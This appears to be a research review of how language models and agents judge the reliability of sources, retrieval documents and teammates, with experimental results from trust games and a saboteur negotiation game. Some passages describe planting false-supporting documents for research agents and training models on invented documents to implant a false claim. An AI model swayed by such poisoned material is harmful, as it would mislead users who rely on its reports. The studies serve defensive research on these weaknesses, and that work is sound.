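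Models still differed greatly in how readily they accepted answers from credible sources. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, half of the suggested answers were right and half were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 98% of the suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, and Claude Opus 5 adopted 27%. Opus 5 was harder to mislead, but it also rejected more corrections. Instructing the models to defer less to users also made them less willing to accept answers from reliable sources.

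A model given a percentage doesn't have to count. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compared giving models a summary of 64 observations with listing the observations one by one. The models' reasoning reached the correct overall proportion in 94% to 99% of cases with the summary, and in 64% to 79% with the list. An agent's own history is more like the list, with the further difficulty that the relevant results are scattered among other text.

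In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a longer record and tested how widely they applied it. Two villagers had each forecast the river level for twenty weeks, and one had been right 18 times and the other 10. A uniform prior gives estimated reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.50. If the two possible river levels were equally likely beforehand, an ideal learner should be 36 percentage points more confident in a new forecast from the better forecaster. The models' differences ranged from 15.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 41.1 for Qwen3.5-27B.

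Qwen3.5-27B almost ignored the records in Zhang and colleagues' test. In Guan's study, it could reason briefly before answering, it rated one claim at a time instead of choosing between two, and no earlier trusted record competed with the forecast. We can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered, but they show that a model with a near-zero swap effect in one setup can still use the records in another.

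The villagers then explained local events, such as a recurring fever. When the explanation was natural (goat pens near the river), five of the six models gave the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more credence. When it was spiritual (spirits of a burial ground), the difference was at most 5.8 points. Telling the models that they lived in a village where spirits exist removed the gap between natural and spiritual explanations in only one of the five.

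It is unclear how much a source's record on one subject should count on another. Skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of knowing what causes a fever, yet GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the better forecaster about as much extra weight on questions about natural causes as on the river. Llama-3.3-70B barely used the record outside river forecasts.

### Do models favour reliable websites?

On the web, an agent usually has no written record for a site and must rely on what it learned about the site in training. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a named news site had given a certain figure, and asked again. The 132 sites varied separately in popularity and in reliability, as measured by combined published ratings.

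The models should have revised their answers more for reliable sites, but in matched comparisons the more reliable site produced the larger revision only 51% to 52% of the time. Popularity had a slightly stronger effect than reliability, but both effects were small. In 28% of trials, the models had no reason to revise their answers for any site because they already had the right answer, and they kept it. Among the models studied, the newest of which was GPT-5, larger and newer ones were better at rejecting inaccurate figures but no better at favouring reliable sites.

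Ashkinaze and colleagues then asked the models to rate each site before revising their answers. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones. The size of the revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings but only 0.09 with the published ones. The revisions therefore matched the published ratings poorly both because the models' own ratings were only partly accurate and because the models did not fully use them.

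Telling models to ignore an unreliable source does not fully stop them from using it. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models this instruction and had them write summaries from two sources. When the reliable source was Reuters and the other was unknown, the unknown source still influenced 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries, 29% of GPT-4o's and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Agents that search the web favor some sites over others. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the pages these agents cited came from higher-ranked domains than their search results did overall. But a high rank does not guarantee accuracy, and agents may also respond to signs of authority that anyone can copy. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted documents supporting false conclusions where research agents would find them. The apparent authority of the source and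 the style of the document affected how often the agents' reports endorsed a false conclusion. The document's position in the search results had little effect.

### Retrieval systems that estimate reliability

Developers can also build reliability estimates into the software that finds documents. In standard retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection, ranks the documents by relevance, and adds the top ones to the model's context. A false document that closely matches the question can therefore rank first.

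Some systems use a fixed judgment of how reliable sources are. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a reliability score based on the type of source. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a research agent that scores the quality of its sources and records where they disagree, though early search results can still bias its reports.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates reliability from agreement between sources. Before anyone uses the system, it sends every source the same questions. As in Dawid and Skene's method, it then alternates between estimating the answers, here by a weighted vote, and scoring each source by how often it matches those estimates.

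In one example, the question was when a television series would return. Three of six sources had no answer, two said November 2018, and one correctly said November 2017. The system estimated the reliability of the two wrong sources at 0.26 and 0.32, and of the correct source at 0.89. It gives each source a weight of Nw − 1, where w is the source's estimated reliability and N is the number of sources. The two wrong answers had a combined weight of about 1.5, and the right answer had a weight of 4.3. A simple majority vote would have chosen 2018.

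Hwang and colleagues also tested the estimates on real sources, using news searches to check the sources' claims. The system estimated that one politician's claims were true 17.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% according to fact-checkers. For an account posting breaking news, the figures were 66.0% and 73.8%. But the estimates stay fixed between periodic updates, so if a hacker took over a reliable account and spread false claims, the account could keep its high score until the next update. Hwang and colleagues list continuous updating as future work.

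User feedback offers another way to score documents. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) spreads a small amount of feedback through a network of documents to give each one a trust score between 0 and 1. The system chooses scores that fit the feedback while keeping the scores of documents that support each other, or come from the same source, close together. If two documents contradict each other, it pushes their scores to add up to 1. A document with a score of 0.1 therefore pulls the scores of others from its source towards 0.1 and the scores of those that contradict it towards 0.9.

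The rule for contradictions works poorly when both documents are wrong. If a bridge opened in 1930, a page that gives 1923 should not gain trust for contradicting a page that gives 1932. Feedback was also unusually informative in the experiments. For two of the three sets of questions, Li and Chen invented the sources and put true and false documents in separate ones, so one rating revealed the quality of every document from that source. The system calculates its scores in advance and does not revise them after each question.

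### Few systems revise their estimates after each query

A rare exception is the system that Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*. After each answer, the user says whether it was right. Every source that contributed a document then gains or loses points according to how much the document mattered to the answer:

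new score = old score + importance, if the answer was right

new score = old score − importance, if the answer was wrong

Documents from sources with higher scores move up the ranking for the next question. Lu and colleagues tested this with two small Llama models and six simulated sources of different quality. The system performed better as it handled more questions, and it outperformed a comparable system without the scores by 10.7%.

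This is learning from experience with fixed weights, but the software does the learning rather than the model, and the scores persist across users and tasks. The software also needs someone to report each error. A source can lose points for a wrong answer even if its document was accurate and the model misread it, so the system does not fully solve the problem of identifying what caused an error.

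The scoring rule is also flawed because it subtracts failures from successes instead of estimating a rate. If every document has an importance of 1, a source with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones scores 20, while a source with nine right answers and one wrong one scores 8. The less accurate source ranks higher because the system has used it more. The Beta formula would give them reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.83. Old results also never lose weight, so a source with a score of 80 that began to fail every time would need 80 failures to return to zero.

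Evaluations of research agents give developers little reason to work on this. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) provides one component needed to test learning. It generates simulated websites whose credibility the experimenter knows but agents have to infer from the quality of the content, each site's reputation and how sites cite each other. An experimenter could ask an agent a series of questions on such a web, swap the credibility of two sites partway through, and measure whether the agent shifts its reliance to the site that is now more credible.

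### Source reliability learned in training

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that a model may learn during training, while its weights are still changing, to absorb more from documents that look reliable than from those that do not. They called this implicit meta-learning because the model would be learning which documents to learn from without anyone training it to.

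*Believe It or Not* (2025) found little sign of such an effect in a different setting. The experimenters trained models on invented documents that all supported the same false claim. They attributed some versions of the documents to well-known people and institutions and others to invented ones, and they removed all signs of credibility from others. These changes made little difference to how strongly the models came to believe the claim. Consistency between the documents and direct repetition of the claim mattered more.

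These results do not rule out implicit meta-learning. The invented institutions had no history of being right or wrong from which the models could learn whether to trust them. The documents also presented only one side, so the models never had to choose between a credible source and a doubtful one.

Models seem to learn in training to associate real outlets with different levels of credibility. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports such associations for news brands in models that process both images and text. These associations can help an agent on its first search, when it has no other evidence about a site. They don't help with a new tool such as South, and they don't change when a familiar site is sold, hacked or quietly filled with errors after training ends.

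## Do agents learn which other agents to rely on?

When several agents share a task, each must decide whether to accept a teammate's work, check it or redo it. As with a new tool, an agent can only learn how reliable a new teammate is by working with it. Three experiments from 2026 measured this learning over repeated interactions. From one interaction to the next, the agent keeps a running summary in Chen's escape game, the full history in Chu and Huang's scenarios, and a single number for each partner in a negotiation game.

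### Paying to check a teammate

In Chen's game, four agents each hold one arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers together form a password. In each round, an agent can pass, pay a coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. The right password lets every surviving agent escape. A wrong one kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Each agent starts with four coins. Its score is the number of coins it has left if it escapes, and zero if it doesn't.

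Three of the agents are copies of the model under test, and the fourth is the scripted partner. Chen treats fewer paid checks by the copies as a sign of more trust, since skipping a check saves a coin but risks a death. The baseline is the same model without memory of earlier games, because models differ in how cautious they are with strangers.

A rough calculation shows when an agent should check its partner's answer. Suppose an agent with four coins is about to volunteer and doubts only that answer. If the partner is right with probability p, the agent expects 4p coins if it doesn't check and keeps three if it does, so it should check when p is below 0.75. Under the Beta rule with a uniform prior, three right answers in a row raise the estimate of p to 0.80, so an ideal learner would soon stop checking a partner that never errs.

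The table shows the average number of checks per game, then the share of them aimed at the partner. It leaves out games in which the partner was wrong.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80, 7% | 0.42, 14% | 1.18, 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64, 3% | 0.63, 0% | 2.76, 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86, 24% | 1.33, 12% | 2.11, 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30, 24% | 2.20, 24% | 2.19, 25% |
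| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94, 14% | 1.15, 6% | 2.32, 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16, 26% | 5.69, 24% | 5.17, 22% |

With a reliable partner, the first four models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks than they did without memory. GPT-5.4-mini made 41% fewer, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically clear. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed.

Much of this trust was in the team as a whole rather than in the partner. Multiplying the averages in the table suggests that GPT-5.1 made about 2.4 fewer checks per game, including only about 0.1 fewer checks of the partner. The rest of the drop would have been in checks of its own copies, which were also reliable. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent was describing the whole team when it wrote that earlier games had established "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern".

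### What one failure does

When the partner was wrong in the first game and right in the next ten, three of the four stronger models checked more than they did with a flawless partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned to its baseline rate of checking. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed well below theirs, so they did trust the partner somewhat after its later successes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked as rarely as it did with a flawless partner.

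Chen distinguishes models that single out the culprit from models that re-check the whole team by comparing the share of checks aimed at the partner with the share in the no-memory baseline. That share rose sharply for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but stayed at about a quarter for the Claude models.

The conclusions change when the same figures are compared with the flawless-partner games. After the failure, GPT-5.1 made about 0.8 more checks per game, two thirds of them on the partner. Claude Opus 4.6 also made about 0.8 more, nearly half on the partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 2.1 more, but only about a third were on the partner. On this comparison, Opus directed a larger share of its extra checks at the partner than Gemini did, and Sonnet did not respond to the failure. These are estimates from averages over five to ten runs, but they show that how the models are classified depends heavily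 on the baseline.

Agents also lost trust they had already formed when their partner began to fail. In another version, the partner was right for three games and then wrong in games 4 and 5. Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet 2.87, compared with 1.33 and 2.20 when the partner was always right. These averages include the three games before the failures, so the increase in checking afterwards was probably larger than these differences.

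According to Chen, trust recovered more slowly after a failure than it formed with a clean record, much as people give more weight to bad impressions than to good ones. An ideal learner would show the same pattern, so slow recovery alone is not a sign of bias. With a uniform prior, a partner that was wrong in game 1 needs seven right answers to reach an estimated reliability of 0.80, while a partner with a clean record needs three.

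### Two failures in a row

The order of the partner's failures affected the Claude models more than ideal counting would predict. The table compares three schedules with two failures each, listing the checks per game and then the share of those checks aimed at the partner.

| Model | Wrong in games 1 and 2 | Wrong in games 4 and 5 | Wrong in games 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.23, 53% | 2.51, 27% | 2.27, 37% |
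| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.13, 57% | 2.87, 39% | 2.11, 24% |

Two failures at the start led both models to aim more than half of their checks at the partner. Two failures in games 1 and 5 had a weaker effect, and Sonnet's share was no higher than after a single failure. The order of failures changed whom the models checked, but the total number of checks was almost the same. Chen concludes that adjacent failures do more lasting damage than scattered ones. The Opus results do not fully support this. Adjacent failures in games 4 and 5 produced a lower share than scattered ones, though that average includes the three games before the first failure.

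A learner that counts successes and failures has no reason to treat two partners differently once their counts match. From game 6 onwards, a partner that failed in games 1 and 2 has the same count as one that failed in games 1 and 5. The learner's average estimate of the chance of an error could still differ slightly between the two schedules, because the averages cover different games and some of those in the spread schedule come after only one failure. With a uniform prior, the average would be 0.42 for the adjacent failures and 0.39 for the spread ones, a gap much too small to explain Sonnet's 57% and 24%.

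Expecting hidden shifts in reliability does not justify the result either. *Human Inferences about Sequences* describes how an optimal learner that expects sudden changes gives less weight to older observations. One such learner is the Dynamic Belief Model, which *Anhedonia and anxiety underlying depressive symptomatology have distinct effects on reward-based decision-making* uses to study human choices. In this model, a source's reliability may be redrawn from the prior before any trial.

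Suppose the chance of a redraw is 10% per game, the prior is uniform, and the learner finds out after each game whether the partner was right. Before game 6, the estimated chance of an error is 0.35 if the partner failed in games 1 and 2, and 0.46 if it failed in games 1 and 5. Before game 11, those estimates fall to 0.20 and 0.25. This learner should be more suspicious after the spread-out failures because one of them is more recent.

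A learner that expects a partner to be either working or broken could reasonably be more suspicious right after two failures in a row, since they suggest a breakdown rather than a slip. But three right answers after that would suggest that the partner had recovered, so the suspicion should not last for the rest of the run.

Chen's explanation is that the models carry a summary of past games into each new one. The summary may record two failures in a row as "the partner is unreliable" but drop a single failure after a few good games. The agents also never see the partner's answers, so they may not have traced an isolated error to the partner. Giving the agents a full record of each game would help to separate these explanations, but the experiment did not do this.

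GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a larger share of their checks at a partner when its failures were more recent, as a learner would if it expected partners' reliability to change. In games 9 to 11, GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at a partner that had failed in games 4 and 5, and 82% at one that had failed in games 1 and 2. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 43% and 21%. Opus did the reverse, with 39% after the later failures and 55% after the earlier ones.

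### Does less checking lead to better scores?

With a reliable partner, scores depended mostly on how many coins the agents kept. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.80 out of a possible four, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.86. GPT-5.4-mini scored 3.44, more than either Claude model, even though it reduced its checking less than they did, because it had made few checks to begin with. A good score therefore does not show that a model has learned whom to trust.

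The ranking changed when the partner failed in the first two games. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 3.79 to 1.92, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only from 3.08 to 2.71.

Across the versions with failures, 99% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's deaths happened because nobody volunteered, compared with 68% of GPT-5.1's. Chen interprets this as a consequence of never learning to trust. The cause is uncertain, because a general tendency to avoid commitment might make a model both check more and volunteer less. The puzzles were also simple arithmetic, and the partner never reacted to what the others did.

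### Choosing the best action when the odds are known

Chen's game shows whether a model changes its behaviour, but not whether it changes it by the right amount. Chu and Huang can measure this because their 324 scenarios state all the probabilities and costs needed to compute the best action. In each scenario, an agent makes three decisions about imperfect partners, such as whether to delegate a job, check the work, help or use a backup. The scenario's full history stays in the context, and nothing carries over to the next scenario.

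The table shows how often each model chose a best action at all three steps. The other columns come from 74 scenarios in which the agent first decides whether to pay for a test of a partner. The test was worth its fee in 42 of them and not in the other 32.

| Model | All three choices best | Bought a test that was not worthwhile | Skipped a worthwhile test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 of 32 | 0 of 42 |
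| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 of 32 | 0 of 42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 of 32 | 2 of 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 of 32 | 4 of 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 of 32 | 2 of 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 of 32 | 8 of 42 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 of 32 | 5 of 42 |

Some of DeepSeek's and Qwen's errors were replies that the software could not read, which ended the scenario early. Many of the other errors were small. On average, Claude Sonnet 5's choices fell short of the best available action by 6.7% of the difference between the best and worst actions.

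Models often responded to evidence in the right direction but still chose the wrong action. Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories. In most pairs, the two histories differed in whether a partner had succeeded or failed. The best action changed between the histories in 31 pairs and stayed the same in five. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its action in all 36 pairs, but it chose the best action for both histories in only 31 of the 36.

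In one of these pairs, the agent had to choose a contract. The cheapest plan was to keep the ordinary contract if the partner had succeeded, and to pay extra for one that rewarded good performance if it had failed. Sonnet and Gemini 3.8 Flash instead chose the performance contract after the success and a still more protective guaranteed contract after the failure. They were right to trust the partner less after it failed, but they bought too much protection in both cases.

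### Checks that cannot pay for themselves

Agents bought unnecessary tests much more often than they skipped worthwhile ones. Across the seven models, they bought 48% of the tests that were not worthwhile and skipped 7% of those that were.

The test described earlier, which cost 0.30 and had an expected saving of only 0.046, is a good example. It comes from an archive scenario in which an agent uses two sources, can test either, and knows that one may be replaced before the work begins. Testing the source that will stay might change how the agent uses it, but raises the total expected cost from 10.01 to 10.26.

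The saving is small because most results would leave the agent's plan unchanged. As a simpler case, suppose a test would show that a source is either 70% or 90% reliable, and the only alternative is 60% reliable. The agent should use the source either way, so the test would improve its estimate of the source's reliability but wouldn't change its decision.

The models got part of the reasoning right. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 107 were of the source that would stay, which is more useful to learn about than one that may soon be replaced. Their mistake was to buy information that was not worth the fee. In the archive scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash bought the test, saw a success and made the best choices from then on, so the waste did not show in its later decisions.

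Sonnet's high rate of testing also doesn't mean that it gathered information well. Seven types of task came in two forms. In one, the agent could learn about a partner by dividing the work so that the partner's result was visible. In the other, it could pay for a check. Sonnet made the best first choice in all seven tasks with paid checks, but in none of the seven that involved dividing the work. Since it also bought nearly every unnecessary test, its success with paid checks may reflect a habit of buying them.

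### Giving models the exact probabilities

An agent could choose wrongly because it misjudged its partner or because it misused a good estimate. To separate the two, Chu and Huang repeated 24 of the scenarios and added to the prompt the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, calculated from the evidence so far. In the delegation example, the prompt after a successful first job would have included a 72.5% probability that the partner was good at the third job. It did not include the average cost of each action.

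This helped only a little, raising the share of scenarios with three best choices from 75% to 83% across the seven models. Most of the increase came from Qwen, which went from 12 such scenarios to 20, largely because it gave fewer unreadable replies. Among 396 pairs of valid decisions made after identical histories, 18 went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six errors and made five new ones.

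The result suggests that many of the remaining errors come from choosing an action, not from estimating reliability. The evidence is weak because each model ran each scenario only once, so some decisions may have changed in either direction by chance. Most decisions were also already correct, which left little room for improvement.

### Finding a saboteur

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, studied the same problem in a setting where one partner is hostile. In their negotiation game, TASMAN, five parties try to agree on a project, such as a network of freight hubs. A deal consists of one of four options on each of five issues. Each party has private scores for the options and a private payoff if there is no deal. In each round, one party proposes a deal and the others vote. The deal passes if at least four parties accept it, counting the proposer,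 and the talks fail if no deal passes within 15 rounds.

One party is a saboteur that secretly wants the talks to fail. It has a plausible cover story, so the others can't easily tell it from an honest party with high demands. Every game has at least seven deals that would leave each of the four honest parties at least as well off as with no deal.

Sarker and colleagues compared three ways for agents to set trust scores for one another. The same agents play 20 games together. After each game, every agent gives each of the others a score between 0 and 1, starting from 0.5, and only these scores carry over to the next game. In the first method, the agent counts good and bad behaviour, and software turns the counts into a score using a Beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9. In the second, the agent scores the others on five fixed measures, such as how often an agent's rejection was decisive.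 In the third, the agent uses its own criteria.

A score keeps much less information than a summary or a full history. For example, 0.5 could mean that the agent knows nothing about a party or that it has seen equal amounts of good and bad behaviour. The agent also cannot reconsider an old judgment from the score alone.

The agents still scored the saboteur below every honest party most of the time, which Sarker and colleagues count as detecting it. This would happen 25% of the time by chance. In the main version, agents built on Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the saboteur in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. Over all 20 games, the Beta method detected it 89.5% to 95.4% of the time. Results for the other methods depended more on the model. When agents used their own criteria, Gemini detected the saboteur about 98% of the time and Grok 75% to 89%.

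An agent can pass this test without suspecting sabotage. With the Beta method, the saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to its starting value, while the honest parties' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. The agents also disagreed about what trust meant. When Grok agents used their own criteria, those told to bargain hard gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while the more flexible ones gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often took constant rejection as a sign that a party was predictable and therefore reliable.

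### The trust–agreement gap

Knowing whom to distrust did not reliably help the agents reach a deal. Some agents received only their scores and a short definition of them, while others also received guidance on how to use the scores. One example in the guidance was that a party whose votes never matched its words might already be a lost vote, so a proposer should try to satisfy everyone else.

The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a deal when agents set the scores by their own criteria. In two control conditions, agents received the guidance, but the scores were all fixed at 0.5 in one and drawn at random in the other.

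| Model and honest parties | No scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance | Fixed scores and guidance | Random scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 36.5 | 46.5 |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 45.0 | 68.5 | 49.0 | 55.5 |
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 41.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 48.5 | 52.5 | 31.0 | 33.5 |

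Grok gained 23 percentage points over the version without scores, but only when it had both informative scores and guidance. The control conditions show that guidance alone doesn't fully explain this gain. With one hard bargainer, Gemini gained 16 points with both scores and guidance, and 12 with scores alone. None of the gains from scores alone was statistically clear, so it is uncertain whether Gemini used its scores without guidance.

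Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap as the agreement that a model loses by not using its scores as well as it could:

gap = highest agreement rate possible with these scores − actual agreement rate

The highest agreement rate is unknown because nobody can test every instruction, but any instruction that does better with the same scores gives a minimum for the gap. The experimenters therefore gave the scores that Grok had formed without guidance to Grok agents with guidance. With one hard bargainer and the Beta method, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%, so the gap was at least 30.5 points. It was at least 28.0 points for the fixed measures and at least 16.5 for Grok's own criteria. With two hard bargainers, the differences were only 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

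Averaged over the three methods with one hard bargainer, guidance raised agreement by 25.0 points when agents used the old scores and by 25.8 points when they also formed new scores under guidance. Better scores therefore did not explain the improvement.

### Why knowing the saboteur was not enough

The voting rule makes knowing who the saboteur is very useful. A deal can pass with one rejection, but the saboteur will nearly always reject it, so any honest agent that also rejects an acceptable deal should expect it to fail.

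Many agents didn't draw this conclusion. With two hard bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failed games, and up to 48% of Grok's, included a deal that every honest party could have accepted but that one honest party rejected along with the saboteur. The agent that rejected the deal had usually detected the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive. Some agents drew the opposite conclusion. One expected the saboteur to reject the deal and took this to mean "the deal's failure regardless of my vote".

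Holding out can be sensible if a better deal is likely. Suppose an agent gets 62 without a deal, has an offer worth 77 and hopes for one worth 92. It should reject the offer only if it has more than a 50% chance of getting the better deal, because 0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 62 = 77. Few agents could expect odds that good in games that failed about half the time.

Agents also used trust where it mattered less. They were 9 to 40 percentage points more likely to accept an acceptable deal from a trusted proposer than from a distrusted one. A voter has exact information about what a deal is worth to it, so the proposer's character matters only as evidence of whether a better deal is available. Guidance led Grok to vote for more acceptable deals and to build proposals that could pass without the saboteur. Gemini mostly disregarded its scores when casting a decisive rejection.

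Some of the gap may come from the instructions. The prompt told hard bargainers to reject deals that barely beat their no-deal payoff and to settle only if they had strong evidence that the others had nothing more to give. One Gemini agent rejected a deal on the grounds that its role as a hard bargainer required it. An agent that follows such a role too closely may still understand its scores.

The main results also come from two models that had room to improve. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4-mini already reached a deal in about 95% of games without any scores. Non-reasoning versions of Grok and GPT-5.4-mini often accepted deals worse than no deal. Giving the non-reasoning Grok scores based on the fixed measures, with guidance, cut its agreement rate from 66.5% to 41.0%, so trust scores can also do harm.

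### Consulting better-informed peers

In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) also found that reliance changed without clearly improving results. Six agents answered questions that required facts from two passages. Each agent had one passage, and only two agents had useful ones. Over three rounds, each agent read a previous answer, either another agent's or its own, and then revised its answer. Software outside the model chose whose answer each agent read and learned from whether the revised answers were good.

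The experimenters saved the software's records from 40 questions and reused them for the next 40. Compared with starting afresh, this raised the share of all choices that consulted other agents with useful passages by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 4.1 for Gemma-4-31B. Accuracy, scored from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answer, fell 1.3 points for Qwen3-32B and rose 0.2 for Gemma-4-31B. Both accuracy differences could be due to chance.

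The study could easily have missed a small benefit. Qwen agents with useful passages initially scored about 37 points higher than the others, and readers adopted a different answer about a quarter of the time. Sending 5% more consultations to the better-informed agents would therefore raise scores by only about half a point per round, much less than the uncertainty in the result.

In one condition, Qwen3-32B saw each peer's record and chose whom to consult. It scored 25.2, compared with 27.3 when peers were chosen at random and 29.3 when the software chose them. The model answered without written reasoning, and the record included nine technical measures for each peer, so the score might have been higher with a clearer record or a reasoning model.

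The experimenters also tested a hidden shift by giving the useful passages to different agents after the first 40 questions. After the shift, the saved records reduced the accuracy of a third model, Qwen3.5-9B, by 1.5 points compared with starting afresh. When the roles stayed the same, the difference was 0.1 points. The gap between these two effects was not statistically clear, but it was in the direction expected if old records slow down learning.

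*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories (2026)* gives GPT-5.1 agents a richer kind of memory as they play repeated games of Avalon, in which some players secretly work against the rest. After each game, all roles become public, and the agents write reflections on the other players to read before the next one. The agents therefore learn for certain who deceived them, which the parties in TASMAN never do. But players normally get new roles each game, so knowing that someone was a traitor is of little help in predicting their next role. Knowing how that player tends to behave in each role might still be useful in later games.

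### Asking models whom they trust

What a model reports about its trust in another agent may not predict its behaviour, though asking would be simpler than watching what it does. When asked, models can often judge other agents' reliability well from a record. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, most models picked out the most reliable peer more than 90% of the time on one set of questions.

*Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach et al., 2025) compared three measures of trust between two copies of the same model. The first was a psychological questionnaire, with items such as whether the other party behaves consistently. The second was a set of investment games, in which one copy can hand over money hoping the other will return more. The third was persuasion, or how often one copy changed its answer after the other argued against it.

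Before each test, the experimenters tried to build trust through friendly conversation, a prewritten dialogue or a prompt that described an existing relationship. They checked whether the methods that raised one measure also raised the others. Measures of the same kind agreed closely, but correlations between different kinds ranged from low to strongly negative. For instance, combining conversation with a prompt about the relationship worked best for persuasion and worst for the investment games.

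Friendly conversation also made models easier to persuade, even when the arguments stayed the same. The conversation contained no evidence that the other copy was right, so the models relied on it more without any change in its track record. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the high questionnaire scores partly reflect a tendency to please.

The experiment tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old, and built trust through rapport rather than past performance. Questionnaire answers might track behaviour better when a model has a real performance record to judge. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts (2026)* also compares stated and revealed trust. Models rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm for 27 tasks, without information about how well either performs, and the experimenters then compare those ratings with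 the models' choices.

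## How do models compare with people at learning from several cues?

An agent that misjudges a teammate may be poor at weighing evidence, or it may have too little evidence. Psychologists have long studied how people learn when evidence is plentiful and easy to see, using a task called multiple-cue probability learning. In each trial, a person sees several cues, which are pieces of information that each predict an answer imperfectly. The person makes a prediction and then finds out the right answer. Over many trials, the person learns how much weight to give each cue. A cue's validity is how well it predicts the answer. For example, a date from South is a cue, and its validity depends on South's reliability.

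### Learning to predict the weather

The best-known version is the weather prediction task. A person sees one or more cards from a set of four, predicts sun or rain, and immediately finds out which it was. Each card goes with each kind of weather only some of the time, so even a perfect learner makes mistakes. Knowlton, Squire and Gluck studied learning of this kind in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* (1994). Healthy volunteers improved from 50% correct, the rate for guessing, to about 65%, and people with amnesia improved just as quickly.

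This result suggests that people can gradually adjust how much they rely on each cue without remembering individual trials. Conscious reasoning probably also contributes, according to evidence that Price reviews in *Distinguishing the contributions of implicit and explicit processes to performance*. A language model with fixed weights, by contrast, can learn only from what stays in its context or notes.

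### The lens model

A person can predict badly because the cues are poor, because the person weights them wrongly, or because the person applies the weights inconsistently. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model separates these causes. It describes the true answer as a weighted sum of the cues plus an error, and describes the person's predictions in the same way, with the person's own weights. Accuracy, which researchers in this field call achievement, is the correlation between the predictions and the true answers:

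achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth. Rₛ measures how consistently the person applies the same weights across trials. G, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the best weighted sum and those of the person's weighted sum, so it equals 1 when the person's weights are in the same proportions as the best weights. C is usually small, and it is above zero when the person picks up something useful that the weighted sums leave out.

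Suppose a person predicts how long bridges took to build from their length and the depth of the river. The cues are unrelated to each other, and their correlations with building time are 0.8 and 0.4. The best possible prediction has an Rₑ of √(0.8² + 0.4²), or 0.89. If the person gives both cues equal weight, G is 0.95. With a consistency of 0.8 and a C of zero, achievement is 0.95 × 0.89 × 0.8, or 0.68.

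Learning the right weights would raise this person's achievement only to 0.72, while applying the equal weights with perfect consistency would raise it to 0.85. A learner can therefore have a nearly correct idea of which cues matter and still predict poorly because it uses them inconsistently.

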